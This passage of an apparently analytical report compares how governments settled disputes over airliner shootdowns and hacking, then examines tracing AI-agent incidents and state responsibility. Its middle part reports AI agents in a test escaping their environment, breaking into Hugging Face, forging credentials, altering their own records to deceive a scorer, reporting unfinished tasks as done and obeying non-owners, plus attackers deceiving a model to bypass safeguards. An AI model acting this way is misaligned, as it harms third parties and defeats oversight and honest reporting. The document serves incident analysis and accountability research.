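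The Polish government said only that the missile was Russian-made, which did not show who had fired it because Ukraine also used Soviet-designed air defences. President Andrzej Duda said there was no proof of who had launched it, and President Biden thought its trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Stoltenberg spared Ukraine some embarrassment by adding that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility because it had attacked Ukraine. Zelensky first rejected the explanation and later said he could not be certain.

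This restraint worked partly because Polish investigators controlled the crash site and NATO had been watching the airspace, so the governments had to withhold accusations for only a day. Withholding them for the months that a cyberattack investigation can take would be much harder.

### Payment and promises without a confession

The US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The United States admitted firing but said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Iran called the attack deliberate and sued at the ICJ in 1989.

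The two governments settled out of court in February 1996. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It admitted no legal liability, and Iran dropped the case. The full settlement, worth $131.8 million, also closed some unrelated banking claims. The two countries reached it despite having no diplomatic relations during those eight years, though their deep rivalry may well have delayed it.

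The United States and China took a similar approach to their dispute over hacking. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies. China denied the charges and responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. By the summer of 2015 Washington was preparing sanctions, and President Xi Jinping was due to visit in September.

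On 25 September Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Xi could agree because China had always denied doing this, and Obama could present the pledge as a promise to stop. The pledge left out espionage against governments, which both countries practise, so it did not cover the recent theft of some 22 million people's records from the American government's personnel office.

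It is unclear how much the pledge achieved. The security firm FireEye found that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer networks, but the decline had begun in 2014, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the pledge.

### Korean Air Lines 007

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a new rule about shooting at airliners within nine months of the downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, despite their dispute over blame. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down the Boeing 747, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage, killing all 269 people on board. Relations between Washington and Moscow were already among the worst of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union hid the best evidence.

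*The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), a top-secret review for the Russian foreign ministry, traces the Soviet side of the dispute through the ministry's archives. On the first day, Moscow told Washington and Tokyo that fighters had tried to guide an unidentified aircraft to an airfield, that it had flown on, and that searchers had found signs of a possible crash. The news agency TASS published the same text the next day but left out the signs of a crash. A statement published on 3 September added that warning shots had been fired and accused American intelligence of using a civilian plane as cover.

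On 6 September the United States played recordings of the Soviet pilots to the UN Security Council. The same day Moscow acknowledged that a fighter had carried out an order to "halt the flight". It said that the pilots could not have known the plane was civilian and that American leaders bore the entire responsibility. Soviet diplomats told Washington that they had further proof but would not publish it "for reasons of secrecy". The FBI would later give a similar reason for withholding evidence about the Sony hack.

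The published recordings probably helped force the admission, but the Soviet government only adjusted its story to fit it. Its UN mission had orders not to discuss whether any recording was genuine. The American account also had errors, and on 11 September the State Department revised its transcript to show that the pilot had reported firing cannon bursts before he launched his missiles.

The Soviet mission also had orders to stop any resolution "capable of casting aspersions on us in any way", by veto if necessary. On 12 September the Security Council voted on a draft that regretted the destruction of the airliner and asked the Secretary-General to investigate and report within 14 days. Nine members voted for it, the minimum needed, and four abstained. Poland and the Soviet Union voted against, and the Soviet vote vetoed the draft.

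Moscow had no veto in ICAO, the UN aviation agency. On 8 September, Mikhail Gorbachev asked his colleagues how to act at ICAO's coming meeting, according to minutes of the CPSU CC Politburo (1983), the Communist Party's ruling committee. KGB head Viktor Chebrikov replied that ICAO had no right to discuss the incident. Eight days later the ICAO Council ordered an inquiry, and on 1 October its Assembly endorsed the inquiry by 65 votes to 10, with 26 abstentions.

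Moscow still insisted that only the Soviet Union could investigate, but in November it invited ICAO's secretary general to see some of its material. Rabe (1984) noted that the secretary general found no evidence of a deliberate deviation from the route. In March 1984 the Council condemned such uses of force by 20 votes to 2. The Americans had also wanted the resolution to demand that the Soviet Union accept responsibility and pay compensation, but it did not.

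### A ban that named no culprit

While it fought these resolutions, the Soviet government was also preparing to accept a rule against using weapons on civil aircraft. On 19 September 1983 it told its ICAO delegates not to object to discussing such a ban, provided that the discussion did not refer to the Korean airliner and that governments also acted against the misuse of civil aircraft for spying and other illegal purposes.

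The text that ICAO's members adopted on 10 May 1984 met both conditions. France and Austria had proposed it, according to the French Senate, and the 107 states attending approved it unanimously. Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, confirms that a state may order an intruding aircraft to land, and requires governments to prohibit the deliberate misuse of civil aircraft registered with them. *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* (1984), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that some delegates considered that last duty a domestic matter.

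The Soviet Union could accept the ban on shooting at civilian planes because it was consistent with the Soviet claim not to have known the plane was civilian. Western governments could treat the same words as a judgement on what had happened. ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) required 102 states to ratify the ban before it could take effect, and that did not happen until October 1998. The dispute does not explain the delay, since the Soviet Union ratified in 1990 while it was still hiding evidence, and the United States never has. In 2025 the ICAO Council ruled that Russia had broken the ban, Article 3 bis, in the downing of flight MH17.

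The rivals also agreed on a safety measure. In January 1984 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the route needed radio beacons and communications between air traffic controllers. Gromyko replied that their representatives at ICAO should work out a position both could accept. In July 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their control centres in Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk.

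Disputed blame did prevent other agreements. On 13 September 1983 Moscow ordered its embassies to refuse every note demanding compensation, because accepting a note might look like accepting the claim. Washington refused to extend a transport agreement and halted talks on several bilateral agreements to punish the Soviet Union. An accuser can reverse such a choice without new evidence.

### The hidden flight recorders

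Soviet searchers recovered the airliner's flight recorders in the autumn of 1983. Moscow did not tell ICAO, and on 30 November it sent Washington a nine-page list of questions, complaining that others were withholding information its own inquiry needed. Chebrikov advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, not to release the contents because they were too ambiguous. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*, this meant that they did not prove the Soviet case. The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007* reports that the recorders then stayed in military archives for almost ten years.

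The flight recorders from Korean Air Lines Flight 007 came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In October 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, gave South Korean and American officials 12 secret documents, including a transcript from the recorders. He said that every Soviet leader of the past decade had known about the matter and hidden it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Tells of Soviet Atrocities* (1992), Yeltsin's spokesman singled out Gorbachev, Yeltsin's political rival. The next month Yeltsin brought the recorders' containers to Seoul as a "show of friendship and apology", The Moscow Times reported. The original tapes reached ICAO in Paris only on 8 January 1993.

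ICAO had reopened its inquiry three weeks earlier. Its team visited the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia, met three of the divers who had searched for the recorders, and had the tapes read in French laboratories. In 1993 it concluded that the crew had flown on a constant heading for more than five hours without noticing they were off course. It also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the plane was an American reconnaissance aircraft and had not done everything they could to identify it.

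This disproved the Soviet claim of a spy flight. It also weakened President Reagan's claim that the Soviet side had knowingly attacked an airliner, at least as far as the commanders were concerned. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, said in 1991 that he had recognised the plane as a civilian type of Boeing but had not told his controllers, who did not ask.

The facts became clear nine years after the rule, because the government holding the evidence had changed. Yeltsin gained from disclosing them, since this embarrassed Gorbachev and pleased South Korea, whereas Soviet leaders would have lost by doing so. A change of government also brought out the facts in Syria, after Assad fell.

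### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

A Russian government has acknowledged, while still in power, that its forces shot at an airliner. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijan Airlines plane approaching Grozny, in southern Russia. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's aviation agency first suggested a bird strike. Three days after the crash, President Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace but did not say who had caused it. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, accused Russia of trying to hush it up, and relations deteriorated sharply.

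In September 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry said that insurers had settled claims worth almost $4.5 million. Azerbaijan called this misleading because the money came from its own airline's insurance. On 9 October, in Dushanbe, Putin told Aliyev that the two main causes were Ukrainian drones over Grozny and technical malfunctions in Russia's air defence system. He promised to hold those responsible to account.

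On 15 April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation. Their joint statement attributed the crash to an air defence system "in the airspace of the Russian Federation" without saying whose system it was, and it did not mention the Ukrainian drones. Translations differ on what the system did: OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash* has an "unintentional strike", while *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, has the milder "unintended operation". The ministries published no amount, list of recipients or timetable, and OC Media found no sign that Russia had punished anyone. Kazakhstan's investigation was unfinished.

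Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 17 July that Russia and Azerbaijan had settled all questions connected with the AZAL plane crash (Mironov, 2026, *РФ и Азербайджан урегулировали все вопросы, связанные с авиакатастрофой AZAL*, on a Russian state news site). The two countries have settled their diplomatic quarrel, but relatives still have no official finding on why the plane crossed the sea instead of landing nearby, or which officers gave the orders.

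Russia has admitted much less over MH17, probably because an admission would do it more harm. The strike near Grozny was an accident by air defences on Russian soil, and Moscow calls Azerbaijan an ally. Admitting responsibility for MH17 would mean admitting a secret role in the war in eastern Ukraine and might strengthen the case against Russian officials.

### Was blame settled, and was a rule agreed?

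The table sorts 14 disputes by whether blame was settled and whether a new rule followed. Blame counts as settled if the governments most directly involved came to broadly agree on who was at fault. A rule counts if the accused state and its critics adopted a new commitment about the same danger within six years.

| | New rule | No new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blame settled | None | Dogger Bank; Przewodów (among Poland and its allies, not fully by Ukraine); the Ukrainian airliner Iran shot down in 2020; Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 (mostly) |
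| Blame not settled | Korean Air Lines 007 (Article 3 bis); Ghouta (the 2013 Syria deal); Chinese commercial hacking (2015 pledge); Salisbury (ban on Novichok agents); Russian hacking, including NotPetya and SolarWinds (2021 UN norms); Covid-19 (Pandemic Agreement) | Iran Air 655; Hainan; MH17; the Ukrainian laboratories |

The six cases in the lower left cell show that governments can agree on rules without first settling blame. NotPetya is an especially strong example because the UN talks on cyber rules failed before the West accused Russia and succeeded afterward. These cases fit the view that rivals agree when both stand to gain, whatever they say about the past. In all six, the rule named no culprit, so the accused government could accept it while still denying responsibility.

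After most of the events in the upper row, the parties wanted an apology, money or calm, and nobody was seeking a new rule. The row therefore doesn't show that settling blame makes rules less likely. The table also provides only limited evidence against the obstacle explanation, because it compares events that called for different things.

Disputed blame directly obstructed some talks. It halted the US-China working group in 2014 and, by Russia's account, the MH17 talks in 2020, and it probably helped block the 2022 declaration on biological weapons. It obstructs compensation most, because any compensation agreement has to address who owes whom. But a government can pay without conceding fault, as the United States did over Iran Air 655.

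The sample is small and hand-picked. The table probably understates how much disputed blame obstructs agreement, because famous settlements are easier to find than talks that an accusation kept anyone from proposing. Some placements are also debatable. MH17 would move to the left column if ICAO's guidance on flying over war zones counted as a rule. The Pandemic Agreement is a weak success because governments cannot sign it yet.

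Rivalry is also a confounder because it affects both things the table compares. Friendly governments find it easier to agree on what happened and what to do next, as Russia and Azerbaijan did once both wanted to repair relations. Korean Air Lines 007 separates the two influences for a while, because governments adopted Article 3 bis when the rivalry was intense and the facts were in dispute. The Cold War then ended at almost the same time as the flight recorders were released, so nobody can tell what the recorders alone would have changed.

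## Tracing an AI incident to a system, a developer or a state

Moscow could hide the facts about Korean Air Lines 007 for nine years because it had the flight recorders. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a log of the text it received and produced, and the company that runs the model usually keeps it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm or unauthorised access. After one, that company may hold the best evidence of what happened and also be the main suspect.

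### What has to be proved

The hardest incidents to trace involve AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or using websites with little step-by-step human direction. To blame a government for what an agent did, investigators have to answer three questions:

- Which model chose the actions?
- Who deployed the agent, and with what instructions?
- Did a government give the deployer the task?

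Investigators have to identify the system, the developer and any state behind an AI incident separately. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so identifying it does little to show who deployed the agent. Once investigators know the deployer, they still face the old problem of proving that a private group works for a state.

With AI, unlike with human hackers, there is also the question of whether anyone intended the act. Robert Morris did not mean his worm to be so disruptive, but he did mean to release it. An AI agent may carry out a break-in that nobody wanted because its operator worded the task badly or because text on a web page redirected it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that is told to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work and goes on to harass people. A government could also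 order an attack and then call it a malfunction. To disprove that claim, an accuser would need the agent's instructions and logs, which the government would probably hold.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named no suspect. The company did not know whether the agents used a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it without the developer seeing its use.

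Investigators were confident that the attacker was an AI because of how it behaved. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* summarises a list of these behaviours by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. The agents repeated steps that had already succeeded, followed clever moves with pointless commands, invented thousands of lines of log text and left encryption keys where others could find them. These habits suggest that the attacker was an AI but don't identify whose AI it was, and a person who wanted an intrusion to look like an accident could imitate some of them.

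Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the agents did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of the company's later technical account. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, using logs from an outside service where the agents had run code, and compared them with its own records. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines instead.

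None of this showed who had deployed the agents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had that evidence. It had been testing its models' hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to compare what each company knew.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
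| 27 June | – | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents are misusing an internal server; they let it continue |
| 5 July | – | Staff find that the server has been compromised and take it offline; hacking tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its production systems | The company does not notice |
| 16 July | Discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | – |
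| 17 July | – | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | – | An alert reveals unexpected behaviour by its models; staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Says it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online, and makes contact |
| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |

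The credentials connected the two investigations but did not prove that they concerned the same incident. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could also have found them. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same online storage account in its own investigation. A forger could have planted the server name, but it is hard to see how an outsider could have produced all three matches.

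OpenAI then used its own records to identify which models had acted. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, for some of it. Hugging Face could not have identified the models from the information it had. There is no sign that any government was involved.

OpenAI took responsibility five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, much faster than Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for any of the cyberattacks listed earlier. The speed depended on luck and goodwill, because OpenAI happened to find its agents' files and told Hugging Face, which shared what it had. Chocron and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. Two companies in rival states might never have shared their evidence.

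The public account also changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, attributes such revisions to changes in the evidence. That seems right here, but if a rival government had revised its story similarly, its accusers would probably have treated each correction as a new lie.

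### Whose fault is a "rogue" agent?

OpenAI called the attack an unintended result of its models' attempts to solve the test. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that describing an AI agent as acting on its own draws some of the criticism away from the company. He said that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed the instructions in its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, by contrast, stressed that the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

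Both can be right, because Shea-Blymyer describes how the attack happened and Cools asks who is responsible for it. OpenAI's report supports much of Cools's case. Its staff chose to run the models with reduced safeguards and did not stop the run on 27 June. When the company later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

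Nothing published suggests that anyone told the system to attack Hugging Face, so Cools goes too far in saying that it simply followed specific instructions. But outsiders cannot check exactly what it was told. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

Investigators had the agents' written reasoning, a kind of evidence that human hackers seldom leave. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine it, and they received about 1,300 transcripts. According to Forlini, they identified some 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The researchers found that the agents could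 already produce answers to the test and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI had said in July that the models were seeking the test's solutions.

This is unusually direct evidence about motive, but a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what produced its behaviour, and these agents had also altered records of their own actions to deceive the scorer. Access was limited too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is good evidence for a reader who trusts the three researchers, but a government that distrusts American companies would see a short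 visit, arranged by the suspect, to records it had selected.

OpenAI and Hugging Face never had to settle who was at fault. According to Help Net Security, Hugging Face joined an OpenAI programme that gives defenders access to its models, and nobody examined who should pay the next time. Such an arrangement is much easier between business partners than between states, because a state that admits an agent was its own may face legal consequences even if it did not intend what the agent did.

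### Marking what an agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the victim's evidence with the vendor's deliberately. By vendor they mean the company that hosts the model. It can see every text that an agent sends to the model and which account sent it, but not what the agent does in the outside world. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account. Their protocol has four steps:

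1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it.
2. It records when the agent read the content.
3. It sends a description of the content, and a narrow time window, to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches its logs for that window and produces a ranked list of matching sessions, which it can act on itself or pass to the investigators.

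If the operator is not trying to hide, the planted content can be a simple code, such as a made-up reference number in a message to customer support. In the tests, vendors could recover every code that researchers put into a conversation or a simulated hacking exercise. Some codes on web pages disappeared when the agent's software summarised the text before passing it to the model.

A malicious operator can have a program rewrite everything the agent reads, which destroys the codes. The researchers then rely on features of meaning, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a page. Each feature is common, so only a combination can identify the session. The investigators choose *k* features at random from a list of *n* and keep the choice secret. A session counts as a match if the vendor finds at least *m* of the chosen features. For conversations the list had 30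 features, so there are 142,506 ways to choose five. If three are enough for a match, an operator must remove *n* − *m* + 1 features, or 28 of the 30, to be certain of escaping, but the agent needs much of that information to do its job.

The table gives the results with five hidden features.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found, everything reworded | Found, operator rewrites the listed features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
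|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Detection is weakest in conversations, because an operator who knows the list of features can avoid it four times out of five by rewriting messages. Hiding nine features from the operator raised recovery after rewriting to 84.7%. Rewriting also made messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names. In separate runs with six hidden features, rewriting cut the share of exercises that the hacking agent solved from 39% to 17%.

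An operator could also discard every input containing enough listed features to risk a match. At the strict settings Chocron and colleagues chose for this test, this filter discarded 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. A scammer who depends on volume could hardly tolerate such losses. An intelligence service with one valuable target might accept them, or move the agent to a model on its own machines.

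Wrongly matched sessions matter most for accusations. If 10,000 sessions were active in the time window, about 360 innocent ones would match at the rate for hacking exercises. A stricter rule for conversations, requiring six of nine features, would reduce innocent matches to about 20 in 10,000 but would miss a fifth of the guilty sessions. Chocron and colleagues rightly present the output as a list of candidates for review. The real error rates may also differ, because the conversations were synthetic and the rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the detector look more accurate than it is.

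In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials worked rather like the protocol's codes, because they were distinctive strings that travelled from the victim's systems into files OpenAI could read. OpenAI found them by chance, whereas under the protocol it would have searched for them on request. But the search would have had to cover OpenAI's own research runs as well as its customers' accounts.

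The protocol assumes that the agent uses a hosted model and that the vendor keeps logs and answers honestly. It also needs content that the agent will read, so if nobody can contact the agent, someone must predict where it will go next. It does not work for models that operators run on their own machines, which Chocron and colleagues put outside its scope.

Between rival states, the assumption that vendors are honest is as serious a problem as self-hosting. If a Chinese vendor reported no match, Washington would have little reason to believe it, and Beijing would doubt an American vendor that reported a match with a Chinese account. Investigators could test a vendor by planting content through their own accounts and checking whether the vendor finds it. But a vendor protecting its own government could pass every such test and still hide the session linked to the incident.

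### The 2025 espionage claim

A vendor had already accused a foreign state on the basis of its own logs. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic said that in September it had detected an espionage campaign in which hackers used its Claude Code tool. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company expressed "high confidence" in this attribution and said the model had automated 80–90% of the work. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

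Anthropic was well placed to show which model had acted, because it owned the model and had the records. It could also see the accounts and their instructions, but instructions can mislead. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, so an investigator who took the log at face value would have concluded that they were a legitimate business.

Anthropic's records were least likely to show whether a government had assigned the hackers their task. The 13-page report described the campaign in some detail but included no technical indicators, such as server addresses or malware samples, that other researchers could check. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic aimed to frighten politicians into regulating open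 models out of existence. As in the Volt Typhoon dispute, such a motive would not show that the campaign was invented.

China denied involvement. Chocron and colleagues, who cite the report as evidence that capable attackers rely on hosted models, refer only to a "suspected" Chinese state-sponsored group, which fairly reflects the public evidence. Anthropic may have had stronger evidence that it could not publish. That would leave outsiders in the same position as after the Sony attack, except that a company rather than an intelligence agency would hold the secret evidence.

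### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

Other aids could help investigators, but most depend on somebody who hosts the model or is willing to be identified.

| Aid | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the operator's machines | Stolen or imitated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked content | Works if the vendor keeps logs and is honest | Fails, since no vendor has logs | Fails; the original developer's logs are empty |
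| Agent identifiers | Work for operators who register | Work only where other services insist on them | Work only where other services insist on them |
| Vendor's logs | Strong evidence of the model and account | None | None |
| Incident reports | The vendor and the victim can both report | Usually only the victim can | The developer may report a theft but not see the use |
| Model fingerprints | Suggest the model, not the account | Suggest a model that anyone may run | May point to the wrong company |

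In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must be able to tie every AI action to a human being. They propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people but run by AI agents. Each action in the company's name would need a secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace the action to the owners. They do not expect enough firms to adopt this voluntarily and consider legal mandates.

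Certificates that identify an AI agent's owner would help with accidents and careless owners, which may be the most common cases. A spy would not use a certificate, or would get one through a front company. Certificates would hinder spies only if important services refused to deal with agents that had none. They can also be stolen, and a stolen certificate would point to an innocent owner. In OpenAI's case, the agents obtained a key and forged administrator credentials that the company's own server accepted.

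Even a genuine identifier shows only whose agent it was, not who was directing it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to impostors. An attacker could therefore stage a new kind of false flag by taking over somebody else's agent, leaving its owner to explain the vendor's records. Some agents in the study also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so an agent's own account of events is poor evidence. NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

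Logs would expose many such tricks, because a vendor's record of what the agent read should include the text that redirected it. But Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep logs for a limited time, and governments often take months or years to accuse anyone, so the logs may be gone by the time investigators ask for them. Longer retention would help, but it would also mean storing the private conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Incomplete logs also prove little when they show no sign of wrongdoing. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases, but Dubach cautions that this doesn't mean no data was taken.

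Companies could also report incidents more systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. METR wants companies to track such events, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse training data. A shared record would let a victim compare an unexplained intrusion with a developer's known escape. This approach would work best for companies already inclined to admit mistakes, and a state laboratory running a secret programme would be unlikely to take part.

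Open-weight models remove the vendor as a source of evidence only if operators run them themselves. Many people use them through hosting companies, which keep accounts and logs much as OpenAI does. When an operator runs the model privately, the victim and any outside services still have their own records, as Hugging Face did, but there are no vendor records showing the model, the instructions and the reasoning.

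Researchers can sometimes recognise a model from its answers to chosen questions, but Chocron and colleagues note that this cannot distinguish between customers who use the same model. If somebody steals a model's parameters, the method will lead investigators to the company that was robbed. A model trained to imitate another might also resemble the original closely enough to confuse them.

A model's nationality is an especially poor clue to who is responsible for an attack. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American ones, and anybody could have used the same Chinese model to attack. If the operator ran the model privately, investigators would have to look for servers, payments, informants and intercepted messages, as they do with human hackers. They would also have to establish whether the operator had meant the agent to attack, probably without transcripts like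 those that resolved much of that question at OpenAI.

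## State responsibility for AI incidents and the US-China alert channel

After investigators trace an AI agent to its operator, a victim state still has to show that a government is legally responsible for the agent's actions. No international court appears to have decided such a case. The rules of state responsibility predate AI agents but are broad enough to cover them, and the facts of an incident are often less clear than the law.

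### Three incidents

Suppose a navy's cyber unit sends an AI agent to map a rival's networks. The agent's orders forbid it to change anything, but it shuts down a port's cargo system. The unit is a state organ, so its conduct counts as the state's, and under Article 7 this holds even when an organ disobeys orders. The port's government would have to prove that the agent belonged to the navy and that the shutdown broke an obligation, most likely the duty to respect its sovereignty. It would probably not have to prove that anyone in the navy intended the shutdown.

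The navy's government might plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state if an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, but not if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk. A navy that releases software it knows can ignore instructions has probably accepted that risk.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a private laboratory's test environment and enters a foreign ministry's network. The laboratory holds no public power and nobody in government directed the intrusion, so the laboratory's home state is not responsible for it. A military contract with the laboratory would not change this unless officials had also controlled the operation that led to the intrusion.

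The answer could be different if an intelligence service asked a contractor to find out what the ministry was planning, and the contractor's agent decided to hack the ministry. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8 distinguishes unauthorised acts that were incidental to the mission from those that clearly went beyond it. Hacking looks incidental to such a request, so a government could not avoid responsibility just by keeping its instructions vague.

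If the home state's officials gave no instructions, the ministry's government could still argue that the home state failed to exercise due diligence. The ministry's government would have to show that those officials knew, or should have known, that the laboratory's tests endangered other countries' networks, and that they could have acted. Before July 2026, officials could have replied that hardly anyone expected a test to end in a real break-in, but that reply is much weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Governments still disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace.

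Finally, suppose that unknown people download an open-weight model, run it on rented servers in four countries and attack a power company. The developer's home state is not responsible merely because a private firm published the model. The states hosting the servers might be responsible if they knew about the attack and let it continue. The victim need not identify the attackers, as the Corfu Channel case showed. But Albania was watching one narrow channel, and no government watches every rented server that way. A claim against a host state becomes realistic once the victim has warned it and it has done nothing.

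The victim may also be able to act without blaming anyone. Article 25, on necessity, excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm other states' essential interests. This might cover disabling a server abroad while the attackers are still unknown. But courts rarely accept the plea, and a government that could have called the host state would struggle to argue that it had no other option.

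| Incident | Does a state answer? | Ground | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military agent exceeds its orders | Yes, if the act broke an obligation | Articles 4 and 7 | The agent was the military's, and the act was a breach |
| Private laboratory's agent enters a foreign network by accident | Not for the intrusion itself; perhaps for failing to prevent it | Due diligence, if binding | The agent's origin, and that officials knew of the danger and could have acted |
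| Unknown people misuse an open-weight model | Usually not; perhaps a state that hosts the servers | Due diligence, if binding | Where the attack ran from, and that the host state knew and did not act |

### Does autonomy break the link?

The answer about the navy depends on treating an AI agent as a tool, like a torpedo that turns the wrong way. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, among them the United States, Russia and China, endorsed a principle on autonomous weapons that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle is not binding, but it would be awkward for any of the three to argue the opposite. It also has a practical purpose, because if autonomy excused a state, governments could escape responsibility by giving their most dangerous operations to machines.

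The opposing view starts from the Commission's own commentary, which explains that an act of a state must involve an act or omission by human beings. If nobody chose to close the port, the only human act was releasing the agent. The victim would then have to show that the release was itself a breach, for example because the navy had tested the agent carelessly, whereas on the tool view it would only have to show whose agent it was. Evidence of such a breach would be in the navy's files.

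The tool view fits armed forces better, because an agent that ignores its orders is not obviously different from a soldier who does. Autonomy matters more where breaching the obligation requires intent. A state commits genocide only if it intends to destroy a group, and a malfunction would not involve that intent. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon might commit a grave violation of the laws of war for which no individual was criminally guilty, and proposed that states pay for the harm anyway.

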